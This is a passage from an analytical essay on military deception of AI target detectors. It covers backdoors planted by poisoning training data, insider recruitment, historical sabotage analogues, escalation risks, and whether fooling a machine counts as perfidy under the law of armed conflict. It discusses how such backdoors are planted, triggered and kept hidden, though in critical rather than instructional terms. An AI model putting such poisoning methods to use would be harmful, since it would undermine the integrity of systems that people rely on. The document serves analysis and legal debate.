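3. The corruption will still work, and still be secret, when war comes.
4. It will not harm the deceiver's own side, its allies or civilians.
5. If the enemy does find it, the operation still pays, because the enemy stops trusting its systems.

Conti hardly discusses the second premise, which is probably the weakest.

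### Getting in

Conti accepts that China and Russia are learning to protect their training data, so he proposes recruiting insiders. He thinks an engineer on the enemy's AI staff would give the best chance of success, though this is also the hardest and riskiest method. As evidence that it is feasible, he notes that many Chinese doctoral students in AI go to the United States and that over 90% of them stay after graduating. That figure weakens his case, because graduates who stay cannot work as insiders in China, and Chinese security officers have good reason to watch the few who return. Conti could reply that one well-placed engineer is enough.

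A poisoner can sometimes corrupt material that the enemy is already trying to get. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel. He passed on 4,000 documents, including a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies still hoped to steal. In *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, Weiss recalls proposing to the agency's director that the Americans supply the items on the list, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. An army that trains its detectors on stolen or scraped pictures could be fooled the same way.

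An engineer who can alter the training data can probably also copy the finished model. The deceiver could then test decoys and printed patterns on the real detector as often as it liked, and leave nothing in the enemy's files. Churchill describes a similar choice in *The Hinge of Fate*. During the Second World War, Germany had a radio station in north-west Spain whose beams guided its aircraft and submarines. On the advice of R. V. Jones, who posed Jones's dilemma, the British did not press Spain to close it. They photographed it, worked out how it operated and navigated by its beams, in Churchill's account more than the Germans did. But a stolen copy goes out of date when the owner retrains the model, whereas poisoned data left in the collection also affects the new model.

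### Finding out whether it worked

The planners of Fortitude could read German messages. The British also got quick feedback when they first used Window, foil dropped to confuse radar, over Hamburg in July 1943. They listened to German ground controllers arguing with their fighter pilots, and they could count the bombers that came home.

Project Eldest Son was much harder to assess. In August 1967 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved this secret scheme to slip sabotaged ammunition into North Vietnamese and Viet Cong supplies, partly to make enemy soldiers doubt their Chinese and Soviet weapons. The *MACSOG Documentation Study* of 1970, a once top-secret history of the unit that ran the scheme, gives the quantities.

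| Ammunition | Sabotaged | Inserted by 1 July 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle cartridges | 11,565 | 3,638 |
| Heavy machine-gun cartridges | 556 | 167 |
| Mortar shells | 1,968 | 821 |

The study lists five incidents, all between July 1968 and January 1969, as confirmation that the enemy was using those 4,626 inserted rounds. In the first, police found nine dead men beside a burst mortar. Technical examination tied three of the other four to the sabotaged ammunition. The list may be incomplete, partly because the scheme was secret. Advisers to South Vietnamese units did not know about it, so when troops found a mortar with its base peeled open, the advisers suggested that the crew had overcharged it. The Americans never got to examine that mortar, and some damaged rifle barrels from another find waited about a month for examination.

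The American command in Vietnam nevertheless told the Joint Chiefs in May 1969 that the scheme was achieving its psychological aims and that about half of the ammunition was in enemy supplies. The table, dated about seven weeks later, gives the share as a third. All five incidents involve broken weapons rather than soldiers refusing to fire them.

A poisoner would have even less evidence of success, because a burst mortar leaves wreckage, while a detector that misses a tank leaves nothing the poisoner can collect. The neighbour in the border case could drive a marked tank past the owner's drones and watch for a reaction. But the lack of a reaction would be weak evidence that the poisoning had worked, since armies ignore many tanks in peacetime, and each trial would risk adding a correctly labelled picture of the trigger to the owner's collection. The neighbour could also poison its own detector,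 trained on similar pictures, to learn how often the method works in general, but only an agent inside the owner's laboratory could tell whether it had worked on the owner's detector.

### Keeping it secret until it is needed

Window consisted of paper strips with metal on one side, cut to a length that reflected German radar waves strongly. A bundle weighing a few pounds gave an echo much like a bomber's. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had suggested the idea in 1937, and secret trials succeeded in early 1942. Bomber crews wanted to use it at once, but Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until Britain had a countermeasure, because German bombers could use it against British radar.

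When Churchill called the commanders together in June 1943, the experts expected Window to cut bomber losses by more than a third. By then Germany's bomber force was shrinking and Britain's was growing, so Britain would gain more than it lost if both sides used Window. The commanders agreed to start as soon as German copying could no longer affect the landings in Sicily. For some months after Hamburg, British bomber losses fell to nearly half their earlier level.

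After the war the British learned that a German technician had proposed the same device and that Goering had impounded the papers because he feared the RAF would copy it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* also records that each side was keeping from the other something both already knew. Holding Window back therefore protected less than the British believed, and in the meantime they lost bombers that it might have saved. Churchill still thought Britain had released it at about the right time, since nobody could be sure how strong the German bomber force was.

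Window differs from a backdoor in two ways that matter to Conti's third premise. Britain kept the strips in its own stores, where delay could not spoil them, while a backdoor sits in the enemy's files, where the owner may find it or unknowingly delete it while clearing out old pictures. Window also kept working after the Germans had seen it, because it exploited the way radar works. The number of German fighters later increased fourfold, but British losses never returned to their earlier level, which Churchill attributes partly to newer countermeasures. A backdoor is fairly easy to remove once the owner has identified the trigger.

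Some invented figures show how the first three premises combine. Suppose the neighbour has a 50% chance of getting its pictures into the collection and, if it does, a 70% chance that the detector learns the backdoor. Suppose also that each year the owner has a 10% chance of removing it, knowingly or not. After five years the backdoor is still there with a probability of

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9⁵ = 21%

If the neighbour knows only that the pictures went in, its chance of success is 41%. A commander who assumed success and sent marked tanks past the owner's drones would be sending them into fire more often than not. Conti seems aware of this, as he rejects the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make misidentification statistically more likely. Planners can use a probability only if somebody can estimate it.

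### Harm to the deceiver's own side and to civilians

Conti expects rivals to poison American models too, and thinks the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. By the test the British applied to Window, that is a reason for caution, because the side that depends most on machine learning loses most if everyone starts poisoning. The usual reply is that restraint would achieve nothing, and the German papers on foil strips give that some support. Chinese military researchers have already written about corrupted training data, so an American operation would not give them the idea, but it could make China more willing to use it.

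Corrupted pictures can also reach friendly forces, because allied armies share footage and public models. Eldest Son raised the same problem, because American and allied soldiers sometimes fired captured rifles. From about 10 July 1968 the American command warned its own and allied units against using captured weapons and blamed careless manufacture, according to the *MACSOG Documentation Study*. The warning protected the troops and helped spread the rumour that enemy ammunition was faulty. Agents reinforced the rumour by leaving a technical report about it in a Saigon bar. A poisoner could warn allies off a data set and invent a reason, but a warning that reached all of them might also reach the enemy.

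The danger to civilians depends on which error the deceiver plants. A backdoor that hides marked tanks does not itself direct a weapon at anyone. One that makes the detector report tanks where there are none can draw fire onto whatever carries the trigger, including a school bus with a similar mark. Conti proposes designing triggers that appear only in clearly defined military situations. That addresses the risk to the bus, but it cannot control how the detector's owner reacts. An owner who notices that the detector is missing tanks may lower its detection threshold, and some of the extra false alarms would be civilian vehicles. Conti also expects the enemy to blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians.

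### "Succeed even if compromised"

An earlier version of Conti's fifth premise appears in the plan that Weiss took to the CIA in January 1982. Weiss argued that the operation would "succeed even if compromised", because if the KGB learned that the Americans were tampering with the technology it stole, it would suspect and reject everything it collected. Weiss reports that altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline and that faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

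The best-known part of the story came later, in a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. Reed wrote that the CIA had planted pipeline software designed to run for a while and then raise the pressure beyond what the welds could bear. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, which quotes the memoir, the result was the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

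There are several reasons to doubt the explosion:

- Weiss, who devised the plan, mentioned the turbines in his article but neither software nor an explosion. He died a few months before Reed's book appeared.
- The dates do not agree. Reed told reporters that it happened in the summer of 1982, a newspaper column in the Taipei Times (2004) put it in June, and Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) put it around Halloween. Unredacted found no primary documents on the explosion and relied on Reed's recollections.
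- Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region that year, told The Moscow Times for *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that the only explosion was in April. He said that builders had left a pipe without a bend or weights, so it rose out of the marsh on a warm day, shrank in the cold night and snapped. Crews repaired it in a day, and it was not on the export line to Western Europe.
- Inside Story, in a review of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it, and that experts thought such code almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982.

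Reed said that the CIA had cleared him to publish the details, but clearance would not confirm that they were true. Pchelintsev had an obvious motive to deny that the Americans had fooled the KGB. The explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it. There is much better evidence for the wider sabotage programme, since Weiss proposed it himself.

The two insiders also disagree on the most important point here, whether the Soviets ever detected the programme. Reed wrote that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell which equipment was sound. Weiss wrote that they never found out. If Weiss is right, his claim that the programme would succeed even if compromised was never tested.

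In 1968 the unit behind Eldest Son planned a purer version of the idea, Project Uranolite, which would have scattered boxes of obsolete beacons, weather sensors and apparent spy equipment across parts of North Vietnam where no agents were working. The planners expected North Vietnamese analysts to conclude that the boxes were decoys but feel unable to ignore them. The American bombing halt stopped the project before its launch. A modern equivalent would be to let the owner find a few clumsily poisoned pictures, so that it spends months looking for more. The deceiver might even announce that it had poisoned the collection when it hadn't altered a single picture.

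Conti describes two ways the deceiver can gain when the enemy discovers the corruption. The enemy either stops trusting its models and returns to slower human decisions, or keeps using them and accepts their errors. He leaves out a third outcome, in which the enemy repairs the model, checks its sources more strictly and ends up with a better system. His premise also helps only if the enemy finds the corruption. It does not help with backdoors that the detector never learned or that the owner accidentally deleted, which the deceiver may keep relying on.

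### Decoys, patches and poisoning compared

A planner weighing poisoning against the older methods would want to know what each requires and how far the deceiver controls it afterwards.

| | Decoys | Printed patches | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | How the real vehicle looks to enemy sensors | The detector or a close stand-in, and the enemy camera's height and resolution | What the owner collects, who labels it and when it retrains |
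| Lead time | Days to months | Hours of computing per pattern, plus printing and trials | Probably years |
| Reuse | Until the owner learns to recognise the fakes | Until the owner trains on the pattern | Until the owner connects its misses with the trigger |
| Control | The deceiver can move or remove them at any time | The deceiver can cover them, but cannot choose the drone's height | The deceiver chooses when to show the trigger, but cannot check or withdraw the corruption |

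Decoys require the least knowledge of the enemy's software, because the deceiver models them on its own vehicles. Poisoning requires the most knowledge and gives the deceiver the least control, but it can create a weakness the detector would not otherwise have.

In his Marine Corps thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Major Brian Strom compared evasion and poisoning on the same problem. He used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates two groups of points with a straight line, on simulated points that each consisted of two numbers. To evade the classifier, he moved a chosen target point just across the line. To poison it, he left the target alone and altered a single training point enough to shift the line past the target. Across 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 165 times as large as the evasion change for the same target. The poisoned classifiers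 were 77.5% as accurate as before.

A simplified version shows why the ratio is so large. Suppose the line lies halfway between the averages of two groups of 100 points each. Moving one point by 200 units shifts its group's average by 2 units and the line by 1. Evasion gets the same result by moving the target 1 unit.

On this evidence, poisoning with a single example is conspicuous and damages the whole model, which an owner's ordinary tests would catch. But Strom tested something close to the crudest form of poisoning. A backdoor needs a new feature, like the triangle on the turret, and Strom's data points have only two numbers each, which leaves no room for one, so the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors.

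Strom also assumed that the deceiver knew the training data and the model exactly. He found that a deceiver who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage, and his poisoning method did not work reliably on a second type of classifier. He noted that military camouflage usually involves large changes, such as covering a tank in foliage, so the smallest change that fools a model may matter less to soldiers than to researchers. He recommended that the Pentagon study the two methods together, and Conti likewise suggests pairing poisoned data with camouflage and decoys. In the border case, the neighbour might put the triangle on real tanks and leave it off dummies. The owner would then see only the dummies if the backdoor worked, and would still have to sort real tanks from false ones if it failed.

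### Whether AI favours the deceiver

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), both researchers at RAND, argued in *Military Deception* that AI may help hiders more than searchers, although planners have long expected better sensors and computers to help the searchers. They gave three main reasons.

First, machine learning can make fakes. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces false examples while a second tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. Researchers had used the technique to make photographs of people who do not exist, and Geist and Blumenthal thought it could imitate the sensor signatures of military targets. It can also produce scenes that look real at first glance but contain nothing a person or a machine can recognise. An army might recreate such scenes on the ground with decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment.

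Their second reason is that an army searching a large area must combine reports from many sensors about many targets, and no exact method works at that scale. Fusion software therefore uses approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers even when the data are good, and a deceiver can look for those cases.

The third reason is that an army has better data about itself than its enemy does. It can record its own forces from every angle, while its enemy has to work from partial, noisy and perhaps false observations. Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would use an army's complete records of itself to design deceptions.

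They were making predictions and had run no experiments. Later evidence supports some of those predictions better than others. Cheap decoys have made Ukraine's air defences waste missiles, but printed patterns still do badly outdoors. Fakes also need to match what the enemy's sensors record, which the deceiver may not know.

Geist and Blumenthal's argument supports poisoning even less. A hider has the advantage of knowing its own vehicles better than the enemy does. A poisoner has to know the enemy's data collection, labels and training schedule, so it relies on the same sort of partial and unreliable information that they saw as the searcher's weakness. The exception is poisoning the enemy's data by showing it false signatures on one's own vehicles, because the deceiver controls those vehicles. A planner persuaded by their argument would therefore have more reason to invest in decoys and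 signatures than in agents inside foreign laboratories.

### What distrust does in a crisis

An enemy's hesitation helps the deceiver during a war, but before one it can make either side more dangerous. Suppose the detector's owner in the border case thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is massing tanks for an attack. The detector raises an alert in 95% of real build-ups and 5% of quiet periods. If a backdoor is hiding the tanks, the alert rate is 5% in both cases.

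| Owner's belief that the detector has a backdoor | Chance of a build-up after an alert | Chance of a build-up after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

An owner who is unsure about its detector still takes an alert fairly seriously, but is no longer much reassured when there isn't one. In the second row, the risk that remains without an alert is about ten times as high as before. The owner may respond by keeping its forces ready and sending more patrols to the border, and the neighbour may read this as preparation for an attack. Even if the neighbour planted the backdoor only as insurance, it has made war more likely.

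Geist and Blumenthal expected something of this kind, a "more jittery world" in which states know that they may be missing something, stay on alert longer and cannot fully trust even sincere attempts at openness. But according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also thinks that better deception may help nuclear deterrence survive, because a state that cannot find all its rival's missiles has less reason to try to destroy them in a first strike. Both effects can occur together, since a state that is deterred from attacking because it doubts it can find the enemy's weapons may still act hastily if it doubts its own warning system.

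Secret sabotage can also confuse the side that carries it out. In Reed's disputed account, American air defence officers saw the pipeline explosion and feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device, until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry. Even if the explosion never happened, the risk of confusion is real, because the officers who watch for attacks rarely know about covert operations.

Conti treats a return to human judgement as a loss for the enemy. It would slow the enemy's decisions but may not make them less accurate, especially if people have more time and no corrupted suggestions to consider. However, a military that has replaced most of its targeting staff with software cannot quickly find enough people. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises the related worry that human overseers may face more information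 than they can judge. Under that pressure, some officers would approve whatever the software suggested despite their doubts, and others would reject correct warnings.

Strom's title refers to suppressing fire, which works by making soldiers afraid to leave cover and so has no such effect on a machine. Distrust doesn't stop a machine either, since a drone will keep using a model its owner suspects until a person grounds it. The owner's losses therefore depend on how well its people cope with a faulty system, which they can practise. Singer and Graham report in Defense One that Chinese commanders already drill their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong.

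## Ruse or perfidy: the law on deceiving a machine

The law of armed conflict allows most trickery. The Lieber Code, which the US Army issued in 1863, accepted deception as "a just and necessary means of hostility" but allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015, *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*). Modern treaties draw a similar line between lawful ruses and unlawful perfidy. But they define perfidy in terms of confidence and belief, so lawyers disagree about how the definition applies when the deception fools only a machine.

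### What the treaties prohibit

The main rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Its examples are pretending to surrender, to negotiate, to be wounded or sick, or to be a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the war.

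The same article permits ruses of war, which mislead an adversary without breaking any rule or inviting confidence in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which include several of the oldest ways of fooling a detector.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis by Kubo Mačák and Jonathan Horowitz for a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, breaks the ban on perfidy into four conditions:

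1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict provides.
2. It invites the adversary's confidence in that protection.
3. The deceiver intentionally betrays that confidence.
4. The adversary's death, injury or capture results.

Soldiers who wave a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender meet all four conditions, but soldiers who wave it only to gain time for a retreat meet just the first three. As Price (2020), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, points out in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, the second trick fits the definition of perfidy but does not break the rule against it. It is still illegal because it misuses the flag of truce.

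Article 38 separately prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other recognised protective emblems, signs and signals, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry breaks this rule even if the lorry never meets the enemy. Article 39 bans any use of neutral states' flags, insignia and uniforms. It also bans using the enemy's during attacks or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

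These rules govern markings, not shapes. According to legal commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, an online guide to proving international crimes, an army may use a captured tank at once if it is unmarked or camouflaged. A detector that recognises its owner's tanks by their outline could classify the captured one as friendly, and the army using it would have broken no rule. The law on enemy uniforms is less clear. After the Second World War a court tried Otto Skorzeny and other Germans for fighting in American uniforms, and acquitted them all without giving reasons.

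An older rule, Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, still applies. Henderson and colleagues point out that the 1977 rule did not replace it. Article 23(b) prohibits "treacherously" killing or wounding members of the hostile nation or army, but it does not define treachery and does not cover capture or damage to property. According to Case Matrix Network, the statute of the International Criminal Court also covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture.

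The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and differs from it in two ways. It accepts the ban on killing or wounding by perfidy, but its Law of War Manual, as quoted by CCDCOE, says that using perfidy to capture enemy soldiers may be lawful. It also takes a narrower view of the limits on using enemy uniforms and insignia. At the conference that drafted the protocol, the American delegation said that regulating their use beyond actual attacks went further than existing law. On that view, infiltrating an area in enemy uniform is not in itself a violation, but fighting in it is.

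### Military vehicles that look civilian

Long before machine-learning detectors existed, lawyers disagreed about whether an army may disguise a military vehicle as a civilian one. The disguise seems to fit the definition of perfidy, because a soldier who mistakes a rocket launcher for a civilian van believes that he must not attack it. But the treaty's example is feigning "civilian, non-combatant status", which more naturally describes a person than a vehicle.

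The Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah was reportedly killed in Damascus in 2008 by a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle. Henderson and colleagues cite a dispute over the case, in which Rogier Bartels argued that killing with military equipment disguised as civilian objects is perfidy and Kevin Jon Heller replied that it is not.

The drafting history supports looking at what the enemy is led to believe. The first draft of Article 37 listed combatants disguising themselves in civilian clothing as an example of perfidy. Price explains that the drafters changed this example because they feared captors would use it to punish fighters who deserved prisoner-of-war status. Article 44 goes further and accepts that some fighters cannot distinguish themselves from civilians. It does not treat them as perfidious if they carry their weapons openly during the fighting and while the enemy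 can see them deploying for it.

According to Henderson and colleagues, land vehicles need no national or military markings but may not carry false ones. In discussing underwater drones that look like fish, they suggest asking whether the deceiver deliberately invited confidence in a protected status or only took advantage of the enemy's failure to notice something. By that test, the neighbour in the border case may park a launcher under a tarpaulin in a row of lorries. But if it paints a bakery's name on the launcher, drives it up to a checkpoint and opens fire, it has probably committed perfidy.

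One weakness of the test is that both launchers survive because somebody takes them for civilian vehicles. The test is still workable, because it depends on what the deceiver did and not on the enemy's private reasoning. It also allows many disguises. An army lorry is a lawful target, so disguising a tank as one makes no claim to legal protection, but disguising it as a family car does.

The rules differ at sea and in the air. A warship may fly a false flag until it opens fire, but it may never actively pose as a hospital ship or a passenger ship carrying civilians. Military aircraft may not carry false markings at any time. The explosive drone boat disguised as a pleasure craft, mentioned earlier, would probably break the rule against perfidy if it killed a crew, because it would still be posing as a civilian vessel when it struck.

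### Whether a machine has confidence

Suppose the neighbour paints a pattern on a troop carrier, and an autonomous gun belonging to the owner classifies the carrier as an ambulance and holds its fire. The carrier drives past, and the soldiers inside kill the gun's maintenance crew. Nobody on the owner's side ever saw the carrier or formed a belief about it. Price's argument implies that this is not perfidy:

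1. Perfidy requires the deceiver to lead an adversary to believe something about legal protection.
2. An adversary is a person or a group of people. The rule speaks of killing, injuring and capturing an adversary, and an object cannot be killed or injured.
3. Software has no confidence or beliefs. It checks whether an input meets certain conditions and then does what its program prescribes.
4. Deceiving only a machine is therefore not perfidy, even if people die as a result.

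Criminal law gives him some support. The American statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". These texts are good evidence of when a court could convict an individual, but weaker evidence of what the treaty prohibits, because a treaty can forbid an army to do things that no court treats as a war crime.

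Price was writing about cyber operations, and his main example is malware that kills enemy officials by entering their pacemakers disguised as a manufacturer's software update. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about a similar case. The majority thought that an adversary's confidence could include that of a computer system, while the minority thought that confidence "presupposes human involvement". CCDCOE considers the same question with a hacked insulin pump and reports both answers without choosing between them.

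The best objection to Price's view is that it separates cases that seem morally identical. He tests it himself on three versions of the pacemaker attack. In the first, the device accepts the false update automatically. In the second, the patient taps a phone to accept it. In the third, the malware first changes the settings so that the phone never prompts the patient. Under Price's rule, only the second version is perfidious, although the patient dies in all three. He admits that this looks arbitrary. He answers that the offence is the deception and not the death, since the officials were lawful targets anyway, and that fooling a device does not make enemies trust each other's word any less.

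That answer works better for a pacemaker than for an autonomous gun. The gun holds its fire because its designers built the law's protection of ambulances into it, whereas a pacemaker's acceptance of an update does not depend on anyone's legal status. If false ambulances keep fooling the gun, its owner has a reason to stop it from sparing ambulances, and the crews of real ones would suffer.

In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) argue that a system relies on a signal, in the legal sense, if the signal causes it to withhold an otherwise lawful attack. In their theory, perfidy between machines has four parts. One side simulates a protected signal, designs it for the way the other side's system recognises things, causes that system to hold back as the law requires, and exploits the restraint to harm people. The intent must come from the people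 who design or operate the deceiving system, so neither machine needs to have a mind. The theory excludes tricks that a learning system discovers without its makers foreseeing them.

White and colleagues warn of a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army builds respect for protected status into its systems, the more easily an unscrupulous enemy can exploit them. If the law allowed such exploitation, armies would have a strong incentive to weaken or remove the protection.

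Raising a detector's threshold could cause this without anyone deciding to attack ambulances. Suppose the owner's drones meet 100 apparent ambulances in a month, of which 95 are real and five are disguised troop carriers. The software spares any vehicle with an ambulance score above 0.5. After losing soldiers to the disguised carriers, the owner raises the threshold to 0.9. A determined deceiver can tune its pattern to score 0.95 and still be spared, while muddy, half-hidden real ambulances that score 0.7 lose their protection.

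The paradox does not prove that existing law already covers deceiving machines, because a bad result can be a reason to change a rule as well as to reinterpret it. A ban would restrain armies that generally obey the law and might otherwise adopt the trick on their lawyers' advice, though it would not stop a deceiver who ignores the law.

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force legal officer whose 2025 work White and colleagues cite, shares Price's doubt that a system running a predefined process can "believe" that it must protect something. He also suggests that machines may be harder to fool than people because they feel no fear, stress or pity at the sight of a wounded soldier. White and colleagues accept some of this but reply that a system that applies a rule consistently is predictable, so an enemy can probe it to learn what triggers the rule. A trick that works once may then work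 on every machine in a fleet, which is seldom true of a trick played on human sentries.

Price also objects to a wider rule on practical grounds. Nearly all of cyberspace is civilian, so malware has to hide among civilian code, and he thinks armies would ignore a rule that treated this as perfidy. The objection has much less force on a battlefield, where a tank can hide in a wood without resembling an ambulance. He compares computer systems with passwords, which the law lets an army use against the enemy because every army should guard its own. But he recognises that emblems are different, because they do not work if armies conceal them or keep changing them. The features an autonomous gun uses to recognise an ambulance are closer to an emblem than to a password.

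Price accepts that tricks of this kind could discourage armies from using systems that distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do. He proposes widening the rule on emblems to cover images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. He and White's group therefore agree on much of what the law should forbid and disagree mainly about whether it already does. An important difference remains because civilians have no emblem. Price's amendment would forbid a pattern that software classifies as a red cross but not one that it classifies as a family car.

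Price's view would also make the same pattern on the same carrier lawful or unlawful depending on how the enemy staffs its system. If an officer reads the gun's "ambulance" label and agrees to hold fire, the neighbour has deceived a person, and both sides of the debate would call the resulting deaths perfidy. Price would not call them perfidy if the software held fire by itself. Because the deceiver usually cannot know how the system is staffed, a cautious military lawyer would have to treat the pattern as unlawful in both cases.

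Price's argument fits the treaty's words better, but White and colleagues' argument fits its purpose better. Neither article cites a case in which a state or a court has dealt with a fooled targeting system. Price observed in 2020 that states had not used cyber weapons in war enough to form customs on the point.

### Seven cases under both views

The table covers cases in which no person reviews the machine's decision and, except in the last row, enemy soldiers die because of the trick. The answers come from applying the two views to these cases, which supporters of those views discuss only in part.

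| Case | If a person must be deceived | If fooling a system is enough | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch makes a tank read as forest | Ruse | Ruse | The treaty lists camouflage as lawful |
| A dummy tank draws a missile | Ruse | Ruse | The treaty lists decoys as lawful |
| A pattern makes a tank read as one of the owner's own | Not perfidy | Not perfidy | Article 39, if it covers signs that only a machine reads |
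| Only a machine reads a pattern as an ambulance | Not perfidy | Perfidy | Article 38 is unclear |
| A carrier sends a false medical transponder code | Not perfidy | Perfidy | Article 38 prohibits misuse of recognised signals |
| A poisoned model treats a secret mark as civilian | Not perfidy | Probably perfidy | No emblem involved |
| A weapon spares a false ambulance and no person is hurt | No breach of Article 37 | No breach of Article 37 | Article 38, if the trick used a recognised emblem or signal |

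A patch that makes a tank look like trees does not invite the enemy to believe the tank is legally protected, because nobody has to spare a tank for looking like trees. The same is true of a drone disguised as a bird. Henderson and colleagues see no legal bar to that disguise, because animals have no special protection in war, although they are unsure whether such a drone must carry military markings. A dummy tank is even further from perfidy, since it invites an attack. CCDCOE reaches the same conclusion about fake military networks that waste enemy hackers' time.

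Most of the printed patterns that researchers have tested outdoors are also ruses on either view. Du and colleagues tuned theirs to lower a detector's confidence that any object was there. A legal problem arises only if the deceiver tunes a pattern towards a protected class, such as ambulances. The designer has to write that class into the program, so the code would be good evidence of intent if anyone obtained it. White and colleagues expect proof to be difficult because a state could blame an unforeseen result of machine learning. That excuse would be less convincing if the code showed that the pattern was designed to get a high "ambulance" score.

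Disguising a tank so that the enemy's system classifies it as friendly can be deadly, but it isn't perfidy, because the law of armed conflict does not protect an army from its own fire. CCDCOE explains this with a case in which hackers swap the two sides' markers on the enemy's tracking system, so that its pilots call off an air strike. Whether the hackers also misused the enemy's insignia depends on what counts as insignia. A narrow reading covers only visible things such as flags and uniforms, while a broader one includes symbols on a screen. A painted pattern that resembles no insignia to a human eye would be hard to count as insignia under either reading.

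**The machine-readable ambulance.** Price discusses a very similar case, in which an autonomous weapon would classify stickers on clothing as a red cross but people would not notice them. He thinks present law does not forbid the stickers as perfidy and proposes the wider emblem rule to deal with them. White and colleagues discuss apparently random noise that a system classifies as a medical convoy. They consider it equivalent to a false emblem if the deceiver engineered it for that purpose and then exploited the result.

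White and colleagues open with a convoy of uncrewed vehicles whose transponders (radio devices that automatically identify a vehicle) send recognised humanitarian codes. The convoy also moves like an evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. One system recommends sparing it, a second accepts the recommendation, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. Under Price's theory, this would not be perfidy, but the use of the code would still be unlawful, because Article 38 protects signals as well as emblems and its ban does not depend on who or what receives them.

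*Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (2025), a law article from Inonu University in Turkey, discusses the related case of forged satellite images that show military equipment as a humanitarian site. It concludes that the images could be perfidious if they shield military operations from attack. That seems too broad, because Article 37 applies only when someone is killed, injured or captured, and a forged image that only keeps a depot safe doesn't directly cause any of these.

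The white triangle in the earlier example makes a poisoned detector call a tank a lorry. If the owner's software treats lorries as military targets, or if the backdoor makes the detector report nothing, the triangle works as camouflage. If the backdoor makes it report a civilian car and the owner's weapons hold fire for that reason, the deceiver is feigning protected status. The technique is the same in each case, but its legality depends on which label the deceiver planted.

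The civilian version is still a harder case for White and colleagues than a false transponder code. The code already had a protective meaning that the deceiver borrowed, but the triangle meant nothing until the deceiver taught the model to respond to it, so the deception doesn't directly damage trust in a real sign. However, the owner's software withheld fire because the law protects civilians, and the deceiver used that to kill. Given the purpose White and colleagues ascribe to the rule, this is probably perfidy.

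What the tank does next also matters. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an army emails a false offer to surrender "some days later" and then ambushes the unit sent to accept it. The delay makes no difference, because the ambush exploits the false offer. The link between trick and deaths is similarly close if a marked tank gets past the drones and fires on troops who had no warning of it. The link is much weaker if the tank survives because the drones ignored it and then fights in an ordinary battle a month later.

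Destroying property through a perfidious trick does not break Article 37, even on the functional view, which also requires harm to people. The neighbour therefore does not break it if the false ambulance destroys an unattended gun. A failed attempt to kill someone through such a trick may still be unlawful. The official commentary on the protocol treats it as unlawful, but the treaty's text does not mention attempts, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts were divided on the question. As armies replace soldiers with uncrewed weapons, more deceptions will fall outside the rule on perfidy, and the absolute rule on emblems will matter more.

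### A digital emblem for protected systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked with research institutions since 2020 on a "digital emblem", a protective sign that software can check, for the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian bodies (*Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*). D'Cunha and Vignati (2025), two ICRC advisers, stress that the emblem would show intruders that the law already protects the system they have reached, but would not block them or create new legal protection.

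Additional Protocol I took a similar step in 1977 by adding light and radio signals for medical transports, because a painted emblem alone was no longer enough. The digital version would let an authorised hospital or relief organisation attach an authenticated marker to its systems. D'Cunha and Vignati say that no international body would approve each use, just as none approves each painted red cross. Anyone should also be able to check the marker without its user knowing, since an enemy force might otherwise avoid checking.

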